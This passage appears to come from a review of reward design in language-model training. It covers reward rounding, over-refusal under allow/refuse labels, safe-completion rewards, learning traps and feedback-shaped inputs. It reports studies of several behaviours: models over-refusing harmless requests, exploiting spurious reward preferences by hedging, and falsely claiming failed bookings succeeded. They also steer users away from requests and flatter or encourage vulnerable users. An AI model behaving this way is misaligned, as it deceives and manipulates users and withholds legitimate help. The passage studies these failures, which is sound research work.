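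These differences directly affect training. Suppose a group contains four correct answers that score −1.3, −8.2, −15.4 and −19.3 under Skywork V1. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of about +1.41, +0.41, −0.63 and −1.20, so the model learns to name Djokovic and avoid Farah, although both answers are correct. A pass/fail checker would give all four the same score, so the policy would not change.

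GRPO can magnify tiny score differences. If four of eight equally good answers score 0.80 and the other four score 0.81, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same advantages that four failures and four passes would get.

High accuracy does not protect a reward model from this problem. Viswanathan and colleagues consider a model that gives an answer of class $u$ the score

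$$r = s\,u + d + \eta,$$

where $u$ is a whole number, $s$ is the step between classes, $d$ is a constant and $\eta$ is an error spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The error is never large enough to put a worse answer above a better one, so discriminative ability is perfect when $\epsilon = 0$. Specificity is then zero, because two equally good answers almost never get exactly the same score.

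Widening the tolerance $\epsilon$ raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability between neighbouring classes. With $\epsilon$ in units of $s$, specificity is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$ and discriminative ability is $1-\epsilon^2/2$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ these are 75% and 87.5%. Their average never exceeds 5/6, whereas rounding at a threshold halfway between two classes makes both measures perfect.

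The result assumes that answers fall into classes of equal quality. If every answer were slightly better or worse than every other, rounding the scores would only discard information. The assumption is plausible for naming a Wimbledon champion and less so for writing an essay. The position of the threshold also matters. If it falls within a class instead of between two classes, half of all pairs of equally good answers get different scores.

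### Rounding a reward model's scores

In practice nobody knows where the classes lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's uncertainty. They run the model four times on each answer, each time switching off a random 2% of its internal units, a technique called dropout. If the score varies a lot between runs, its uncertainty is high.

The researchers use the average scores and their variation to calculate the probability that two answers' scores differ by less than a chosen margin. An algorithm then groups the answers into clusters in which this probability is above a set level for every pair. The clusters get whole-number rewards in order of their average scores. For Skywork V1, the margin is 10 points and the required probability is 0.8.

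In the Wimbledon example, Djokovic and Farah are both correct, but they are 18 points apart and could not share a cluster. Farah and Sock are 0.5 apart, so they would probably share one. Rounding would then give them the same score. This would remove the error of scoring Sock above Farah, but it could not put Farah first, because rounding adds no information about which answer is correct.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on questions with several correct answers. The table gives discriminative ability, then specificity, as percentages for the original scores, the clustered scores and a split at the median score.

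| Reward model | Original | Clustered | Split at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 | 67.6 / 60.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 96.0 / 50.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 | 66.5 / 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 85.4 / 56.0 | 65.7 / 58.7 |

Clustering raised the average of the two measures for all four models, but it considerably reduced the discriminative ability of GRM and ArmoRM. The median split did worse than the original scores on average, because it passes half of the answers regardless of how many are correct. Coarse scores therefore help only when the boundaries are in sensible places.

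Viswanathan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether rounding stops a model from exploiting a spurious preference. They built reward models that mostly favoured following instructions but also slightly favoured hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The preference for hedging came from 10% or 20% of the training comparisons. The researchers then used these reward models to train policies.

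At first, policies trained on the original scores followed instructions better, but they got worse as training continued. In the 20% version, these policies also hedged more and more. On a riddle whose answer was a casino, the policy eventually added "possibly" to clause after clause. The policy trained on clustered scores hedged a little, settled on a plain answer and kept its ability to follow instructions. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well in the 10% version but failed badly in the 20% version, so limiting the range of scores is no substitute for removing the small differences between them.

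The experiment favors the method because the spurious preference was weaker than the preference for correct answers. If a reward model valued hedging as much as correctness, hedged and plain answers would fall into different clusters, and rounding would preserve the difference.

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained policies with the four ordinary reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty. They evaluated them on one instruction-following test and two mathematics tests. This made 24 comparisons, with three runs on each side. Clustered scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and the other 14 had no significant difference. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on MATH, the harder mathematics test. The model scored 47.2% before this training.

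| Reward model | KL penalty | Original scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Low | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | Low | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | Low | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | Low | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | High | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | High | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | High | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
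| ArmoRM | High | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

"Never significantly worse" is a weak guarantee with three runs. With Skywork V2 and the high penalty, clustering lowered the average by 18 points because one run failed, but the spread was so wide that the drop was not significant. The largest gains came with ArmoRM and GRM, the two reward models that gained the most specificity from clustering. Even there, clustering mostly prevented damage, since three of the four clustered results are still below the starting score of 47.2%.

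All of these training runs started from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used GRPO. Rounding might help less with RLOO, which would leave small differences in score small. Clustering increased GRPO's average running time by 15%.

### Why a more accurate reward model may not help

Developers could keep the fine scores and look for a reward model that ranks answers more accurately. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which a reward model scores the preferred answer above all the rejected ones. Shang and colleagues argue that this measure counts many harmless mistakes. If the policy's own answers score 0 on average, a reward model that gives the preferred answer −3 and a rejected one −2 has ranked them wrongly, but training will generally make neither answer more likely.

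Their harm-aware accuracy ignores a wrong ranking when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each. They measured the improvement with ArmoRM, which stood in for the true reward and was not among the 13.

The new measure was usually better than plain ranking accuracy at predicting which reward models would lead to the most improvement. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

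ArmoRM is an imperfect stand-in for the truth, since it had the lowest specificity of the four models that Viswanathan and colleagues tested. Some of the measured improvement may reflect ArmoRM's own spurious preferences. But Shang and colleagues found similar trends with a different stand-in and with a GPT model as the judge. The number of fine rankings a reward model gets right is evidently a poor guide to how well it will train a policy.

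### How many levels?

A designer can choose any number of levels between pass/fail and a continuous score. In White and colleagues' 2024 rating-based method, the people who grade the behaviour decide which differences matter. Clustering instead starts from continuous scores and infers the grades.

*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) directly compares rewards with different numbers of levels. The model sees a screenshot and an instruction, such as to open a colour picker, and predicts the point to click. The test counts a click as correct if it lands inside the box around the right element. The reward can also depend on how far the click is from the edge of the box, whether inside or outside it.

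Feizi and colleagues trained an early version of a 3-billion-parameter model with 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels of reward. Average accuracy over three tests was 65.1%, 65.2%, 65.2% and 64.8%, respectively. They chose six levels, which did best on one of the tests. But the averages differ by at most 0.4 points and the researchers report no measure of spread, so these results don't support preferring any of the four.

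Two features of this task may explain why the number of levels made so little difference. The test is pass/fail, so a two-valued reward already measures exactly what the test counts, and extra levels can help only by guiding the model towards the box. The model had also learned most of the skill by imitating examples. In the final 3-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning raised average accuracy over five tests only from 66.4% to 68.4%, which left little room for differences between rewards.

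Much of the six-level reward's range also depends on how close a hit is to the centre of the box, which doesn't affect the test score. A click just outside the box scores −0.1, one just inside scores +0.1, and one near the centre scores +1. Moving from just outside to just inside therefore adds 0.2, while moving from the edge to the centre adds 0.9. With a two-valued reward of −1 and +1, a hit always scores 2 more than a miss. Rewarding clicks near the centre may still help indirectly by making hits more reliable.

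Feizi and colleagues also tried a continuous reward, equal to 1 minus the distance from the box as a fraction of the largest possible distance. They found it less stable than the two-valued reward and attributed this to weak gradients. If the largest possible distance is 2,000 pixels, a click that misses by 20 pixels earns 0.99 and a hit earns 1. That difference of 0.01 is 200 times smaller than under the two-valued reward, and RLOO, the training method they used, does not enlarge small differences. A score can therefore have many values and still barely distinguish the outputs a model produces.

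### When each choice works better

Pass/fail scoring suits tasks that the starting model sometimes solves completely, because training can reinforce those successes without also reinforcing half-right answers. If complete successes are too rare, some form of partial credit is probably necessary, unless progress on easier prompts carries over.

Partial credit is safest when failed responses that score higher are also closer to full success. A developer can check this roughly before training by sampling responses from the starting model. Suppose the model meets the hard constraint in 8% of the responses that meet the easy one and in 2% of those that do not. Rewarding the easy constraint should then lead the model to meet the hard one more often. If the percentages were reversed, partial credit would push the model away from full success. This relation can change as the model learns, so the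 check is worth repeating during training.

For reward models, whether finer scores are better depends on whether small differences in score reflect real differences in quality. Rounding helps when many answers are equally good and the spurious differences between their scores are smaller than the differences that reflect quality. It hurts when quality varies continuously or when good and bad answers end up in the same category. Scores from a program that counts passed tests or matching parameters have less of this noise, so there is less reason to round them. But even an accurate count can lead the policy to converge on a mediocre answer.

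## Do allow-or-refuse labels make models turn away harmless requests?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. In the simplest version of this training, the model earns a reward of 1 for answering a request labelled "allowed" or refusing one labelled "disallowed", and 0 otherwise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT to either answer or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent.

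If every label is correct, this reward discourages over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), because refusing an allowed request scores 0. So over-refusal must have another cause, such as a request that fits neither label or a model that can't tell two similar requests apart. Over-refusal is a form of withdrawal, like abstaining for lack of knowledge, except that the model may know the answer.

### One ambiguous request

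Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and how much gas they produce. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, but a few may want to cause harm. The model could answer in full, refuse, or give a safe partial answer that names the products to keep apart and explains what to do after exposure, but leaves out the amounts. The values in this table are illustrative averages over everyone who might ask.

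| Response | Worth | Score if labelled "disallowed" | Score if labelled "allowed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the "disallowed" label, the reward is 0.9 too high for the refusal and 0.8 too low for the partial answer. If four of eight rollouts answer in full, two answer partially and two refuse, GRPO gives the refusals an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so training favours the least useful response. Because the model uses the same parameters for all requests, this may also make it more likely to refuse a plainly harmless question, such as where to store bleach.

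The "allowed" label reverses the signs. Refusals get −1.73 and the other six rollouts +0.58, so nothing favours leaving out the amounts. (A stricter grader might count the partial answer as incomplete and fail it under both labels.)

Yuan and colleagues show both errors in OpenAI's o3. They asked it for the electrical specifications needed to remotely ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. The model answered fully when they phrased the request as a neutral engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

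### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers test models on both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of the harmless kind. XSTest, a widely used test set, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that it answers with unsafe content. Both rates are necessary because a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero.

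Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 models with publicly available weights. These are their results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
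| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. Airavata did badly on both and Qwen did well on both, so a model can be safe without frequently refusing harmless requests. Within a single model, though, a greater readiness to refuse could still raise one rate and lower the other.

The models in this audit are older than the audit, and their refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, 4.22% on XSTest and 2.80% on BOLD, a set of mostly neutral prompts about people and groups. A developer's own test can therefore give a much lower refusal rate than a public one even if the model is no better.

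Developers report very low over-refusal rates for recent commercial models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives a rate of 0.08%, compared with 0.05% for Claude Opus 4, a difference within the margin of error. Opus 4.1 also gave harmless responses to 98.76% of prohibited requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic claims that the model has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

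The trade-off is still visible in cybersecurity, where the same request often has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic tested such requests in its coding tool and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Collecting only one answer per prompt can also miss refusals that happen only some of the time. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a writer describes asking Claude for help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused despite repeated explanations, then agreed when given the same prompts in a new conversation. This is only an anecdote, but Al Hasan and Biswas could not have detected such variation because they always took the model's most likely next token.

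### Rewarding the safest useful answer

OpenAI's alternative, which Yuan and colleagues call safe completion, scores the model's output instead of checking whether it made the right choice between answering and refusing. One reward model gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, with intermediate values for minor violations. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

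$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a safer alternative. In the cleaning example, suppose the full answer has $h = 1$ and $s = 0.3$, the partial answer $h = 0.8$ and $s = 1$, and a flat refusal $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. With the same eight rollouts, GRPO would give the full answers an advantage of −0.29, the partial answers +1.64 and the refusals −1.06, so training would favour the partial answer.

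OpenAI also changed the examples that the model learns to imitate before reinforcement learning. They now include direct answers, safe completions that stay general, and refusals that suggest alternatives. Under its old policy on illicit behaviour, OpenAI judged whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now judges whether the response would make harm materially easier.

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but also differed in many other ways. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times. An AI grader judged whether each answer was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

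On ambiguous prompts, the safe-completion version in the controlled experiment was safer and slightly more helpful than the refusal-trained one. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers to ambiguous prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3. In a separate evaluation of the controlled models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained ones.

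These results are weaker evidence about harmless requests. In the controlled experiment, helpfulness on clearly harmless prompts rose only slightly, although the gain was statistically significant. The largest gain, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, where refusing is usually correct. On the helpfulness scale, a flat refusal gets 1, a refusal that adds safety information gets 2, and one that offers useful alternatives can get 3. Much of the gain on malicious prompts therefore came from better refusals and doesn't show that the model refused less often.

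A test on 620 prompts related to biological weapons is more relevant because it included harmless prompts that only looked dangerous. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about 0.5 points without reducing safety. But this average covers all the prompts, so it doesn't show how much the harmless ones contributed.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of coarse labels. Safe-completion training added levels to the safety score, but it also rewarded helpfulness, judged the output instead of the request and used different examples. A version that allowed only 0 or 1 for $s$ and kept everything else would show how much the extra levels matter. The partial answer about cleaners would still get the highest reward there, 0.8, because it doesn't violate the policy at all.

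In later system cards, including GPT-5's, OpenAI reports that it continued to use safe-completion training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure, which only checks that the model's response and actions are not disallowed, so a refusal would pass. OpenAI therefore tests for unnecessary refusals separately. It reports that Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both in handling harmful requests safely and in helping with legitimate ones. The safety prompts are deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often the model refuses ordinary users.

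Developers' own tests can mislabel harmless requests. OpenAI investigated one evaluation score for GPT-5.5 and found that it came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. OpenAI's policies permit such translations. If the training labels contained the same mistake, the reward would train the model to refuse legitimate translation requests.

### Other explanations for over-refusal

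The wording of training examples can cause over-refusal even when training uses no reward signal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models to imitate responses to 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety-related requests. They kept the requests the same but varied the wording of the refusals. One version opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave a reason, while another gave only the reason.

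Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest when trained with the stock refusal phrase, 71% when trained without it, and 80% when the reason for refusing also named the specific request. When Kim and Kim removed the phrase, compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. They conclude that stock refusals lead models to rely on superficial cues. For example, a model trained with the phrase refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

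Imbalanced data could have a similar effect. Suppose a word appears in 90 disallowed training requests and 10 allowed ones. A model that relies on that word alone scores 0.9 on average by always refusing and 0.1 by always answering. Consistent with this explanation, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said only that they were proud to be Jewish. But Al Hasan and Biswas did not examine or vary the training data, and Kim and Kim kept the mix of requests fixed, so neither study tests the effect of imbalance directly.

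A reward that measures only safety can also lead to refusals, even if it has many levels. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train two small models on a continuous reward learned from people's safety preferences. The larger model's usefulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23 as it settled into stock refusals.

The researchers then trained a reward model to rewrite poor responses, and scored each token by whether it matched the rewrite. With this reward, usefulness fell only to −4.03, and safety improved more than under the original reward. When they added up the token scores and gave the model only the total, usefulness fell to −8.22. This suggests that about half of the benefit came from making the feedback less sparse by spreading it over the response. The original reward was already fine-grained, so coarse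 scores cannot explain the collapse in usefulness.

Some over-refusal is deliberate. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of ambiguous requests from users flagged by the company as potentially high risk. Anthropic has accepted a similar drawback with Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic warns that the model's extra precautions are imperfect and could inappropriately hinder its performance.

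### When a firm line is worth the cost

Deliberate caution makes sense when a wrong answer does far more damage than an unnecessary refusal. Suppose that refusing a harmless user costs 1 and fully answering a harmful one costs 99. If $u$ is the probability that the user means harm, refusing is better than answering in full when

$$99u > 1-u,$$

which means that $u$ is above 1%. If 5% of the people who make a request mean harm, the average cost is 4.95 for answering in full and 0.95 for refusing. The model should then refuse, although 95% of the people it turns away are harmless.

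A partial answer can reduce the average loss, but only if it reveals little. Suppose the missing detail causes a loss of 0.2 when the user is harmless, and the answer causes a loss of $L$ when the user means harm. The average loss is then $0.19 + 0.05L$, which is lower than the 0.95 from refusing only when $L$ is below 15.2. Refusing is therefore still better if a partial answer gives a harmful user more than about 15% of the damage that a full answer would allow. A partial answer about weapons could plausibly do so, especially since, as Yuan and colleagues note, attackers often start with a general discussion and then push for operational details.

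The safe-completion reward poorly reflects how much worse a severe violation is than a useless refusal. The violation has $s = 0$ and the refusal has $h = 0$, so both earn 0, and a group of rollouts containing only these two gives the model no reason to prefer refusing. Rewarding helpful refusals avoids the problem as long as the model produces some. In the controlled experiment, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably less severe.

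Under OpenAI's policy, the model should still refuse if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even when the request is for general information it would otherwise provide. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the boundary between answering and refusing more generally, but having refusals explain the problem and offer constructive alternatives. A user whose harmless request was refused would then get a more useful refusal, but still no direct answer.

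## What happens when the learner influences which inputs it meets?

A chat model that wrongly refuses a harmless request will still receive similar requests, so later training can correct the mistake. A learner that chooses its own inputs may not get that correction, because it stops getting feedback on any input it stops choosing. Researchers first studied this problem in people.

### The hot stove effect

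Someone who burns a hand on a hot stove may avoid all stoves from then on, and so never find out that most of them are cold. Denrell and March described the general pattern in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect. A learner that underestimates an option stops trying it and never discovers the error, whereas an overestimate gets corrected because the learner tries the option again and sees new results.

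For example, suppose a safe option always pays 0, and a risky one pays +3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1. The learner tries the risky option once and tries it again only if its average so far is above 0. Half of all learners get −1, switch to the safe option and keep believing the risky one is worth −1. The other half get +3, which is just as far from the true average, but they try again. Half of these then get −1, which brings their estimate down to the correct value of 1. After two rounds, the average belief over all learners is 0.5, whereas it would be 1 if every learner had to try the risky option twice.

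Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner can underestimate an option without giving it up completely. In his example, the learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero. Ten more draws bring a first average of +1 down to an expected 1/6, while one more draw brings a first average of −1 up only to an expected −2/3.

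The bias is larger when payoffs vary more, and it shrinks as samples accumulate. It reverses if the learner samples more after a bad start than after a good one. A Bayesian learner takes account of the sample size, which removes the bias on average, but Denrell proves that when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most such learners still end up with too low an estimate.

### Learning traps

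In these examples, the error starts with bad luck. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* argues that a similar bias can arise when people attend to only some of an item's features. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a stable false belief of this kind a learning trap. Their experiments produced one in a task where chance did not affect the outcomes.

Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, describe the task and repeat it with cartoon bees. The 16 bees differ in four features with two values each, such as spots or stripes. A bee is dangerous only if it has a particular combination of two features, such as spots and antennae. Approaching a friendly bee earns 1 point and approaching a dangerous one loses 5. Avoiding a bee earns nothing and gives no feedback.

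| Rule | Points from one round of 16 bees | Friendly bees avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Approach every bee | −8 | 0 of 12 |
| Avoid every bee with spots | +8 | 4 of 12 |
| Avoid bees with both spots and antennae | +12 | 0 of 12 |

A person who avoids every spotted bee never gets stung, and so gets no evidence that the rule is wrong. In the 2018 experiments, about 45% of participants settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20% found the correct rule. Missing feedback was essential to this error, since people's choices mostly reflected both features when they also saw the outcomes of the options they avoided.

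In the second experiment by Budiono and colleagues, 19 people in the control group had fallen into the trap after 64 learning trials, and none of them found the correct rule in 64 more. Watching a partner helped some people, even though they saw only the partner's choices and not the outcomes. Of the 25 trapped people whose partner followed the correct rule, a third went on to learn it.

In another group, 24 trapped people watched a partner who used the other one-feature rule. The partner regularly approached bees that the trapped person was wrongly avoiding, which was enough in principle to reveal the mistake. Only a couple of people escaped, and the difference from the control group was not significant. Budiono and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to work out a rule so unlike their own, or dismissed the partner as incompetent.

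How often people fall into the trap depends on the details of the task. In *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps* (2024), Liu, Newell and colleagues used bees with three features and a penalty of 3 points. Of their 75 participants, 48% ended with the correct rule and 21% with a one-feature rule. They fitted a learning model to each person's choices and found that people whose attention leaned towards one of the two relevant features early on were more likely to be trapped. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which children, who spread their attention more widely, fell into the trap less often than adults.

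Penalties can sometimes help people avoid the trap. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) found that fewer people fell into it when losses were frequent, even when participants knew how common gains and losses were. If each loss simply drove people further away, frequent losses would have led more of them into the trap.

### Where the comparison with model training holds

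A policy also shapes its own training data, because it learns only from outputs it samples. Suppose a policy can solve a type of problem either by writing code or by reasoning in words, and its code happens to fail early in training. The updates then make code less likely, so fewer groups of rollouts contain any, and training has fewer chances to reinforce code that works.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a real case of such narrowing. Qwen2.5-Math models start out using both code and words, and gradually stop using code during RLVR. The paper attributes this to training that amplifies whatever the starting model already favoured, so the narrowing doesn't require bad luck early in training. Once code is rare, though, it stays rare because the model produces too few samples of it to learn from.

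Denrell's case of reduced sampling fits a policy better than complete avoidance does, because a softmax never lowers a probability to exactly zero. But his numbers don't apply to a policy trained by policy gradient, because they describe a running average of payoffs and such a policy doesn't store an average for each output.

Punishing an output can also increase exploration. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.90 and two alternatives have 0.08 and 0.02. If the updates lower only the wrong answer's logit until its probability is 0.50, the alternatives rise to 0.40 and 0.10. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested updates from correct and incorrect answers separately. Updates from correct answers improved pass@1 but reduced pass@k at large $k$, whereas updates from incorrect answers improved pass@k at every $k$. The hot stove effect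 in people starts with a bad outcome, but rewarding a good answer may do more than punishing a bad one to stop a language model from trying others.

A person who avoids spotted bees learns nothing more about them, but a model trained on a fixed set of prompts can't stop a prompt from coming up again. The closest it can come to avoidance is abstaining, because a model that declines a question gets a safe score and no information about whether its answer would have been right.

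### Changing one's own inputs

Some systems affect which inputs they receive next. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study learners that can improve their scores this way. Their main example is a news recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict.

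A developer might try to prevent the second by training the recommender to maximise only its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this approach with a small game in which the learner's reward depends on its current move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | +0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. A learner that considers only the current reward should therefore defect every time, although always cooperating would earn more in the long run. In this test, defecting is the desired result, because cooperating means the learner is improving its future situation.

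Learners trained with an ordinary policy gradient method defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many learners in large populations then cooperated. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but those that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher, so selection tended to keep them.

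Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, also reached this result without selection, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited the current cooperation with rewards that came from having cooperated before.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news recommender. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The experiment shows that selection can speed up these shifts, but it doesn't show how often they happen in real services, because the researchers built them into the simulation. Among recommenders with accuracy below 60%, selection did not increase the shifts, which suggests that only fairly capable learners exploit them.

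One proposed remedy is to keep moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner doesn't benefit from the changes it causes. This almost eliminated cooperation in the game but did not work well for the recommender. The result may matter for chat models too, because a developer who repeatedly keeps whichever version users like best is also running a selection step. That step could favour a version that changes what users ask for, even if no single training step rewards that.

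### Training on users' approval

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a two-valued reward that the model's own messages can influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked with these users, and training made responses like the best-rated ones more likely and responses like the worst-rated ones less likely.

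In one setting, a user asks for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The best realistic response is to admit the failure, but users tended to rate that badly, so the reward for it was too low. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is steering, because a user who drops the plan no longer sends a request that the model can only answer with bad news. These conversations had only two turns, so the model was influencing the next message, not planning far ahead.

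A second experiment used therapy-like conversations in which users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Only some users gave high ratings for encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers chose which users the model met, so this is selective behaviour rather than steering. In a live service it could become steering if the users who got encouragement came back more often, but the experiment did not test that.

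Williams and colleagues blame the users' imperfect judgement. The two-valued rating is probably not the main problem, since a user who gives a thumbs-up for flattery would presumably also give it five stars. A finer filter that scored harm from 1 to 5 had some advantages but did not solve the problem, and none of the filters was clearly the best. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. None of these experiments involved real users, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic.

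In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

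Ratings were one of several changes, which also included updates to how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It is therefore unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused. Selection by users also failed to catch the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it largely because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

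Nothing in this account suggests that the model changed which requests it received. Training rewarded agreeable answers too highly, which makes this closer to reward hacking. But in its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating of a single response can't capture such changes.

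### Models that set their own tasks

Some training methods let a model write its own problems, which gives it direct influence over its inputs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model in two roles. As the proposer, it writes programming tasks, and as the solver, it attempts them. A program runs the code to check both the tasks and the answers. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If a fraction $\hat p$ of its attempts succeed, the proposer earns

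$$1-\hat p \quad\text{if } 0<\hat p<1, \qquad 0 \quad\text{if } \hat p = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

The highest reward therefore goes to a task that the solver manages exactly once. But a very hard task usually produces no successes at all. With $n$ attempts and a true pass rate of $p$, the proposer's expected reward is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n.$$

With 8 attempts, this reward is highest at a pass rate of about 0.26. The table compares it with $1-2|\hat p-0.5|$, which Chae, Alam and Rastogi tried in the same system in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025). Their reward is highest when half of the attempts succeed.

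| True pass rate | Expected reward in *Absolute Zero* | Expected reward with a 50% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
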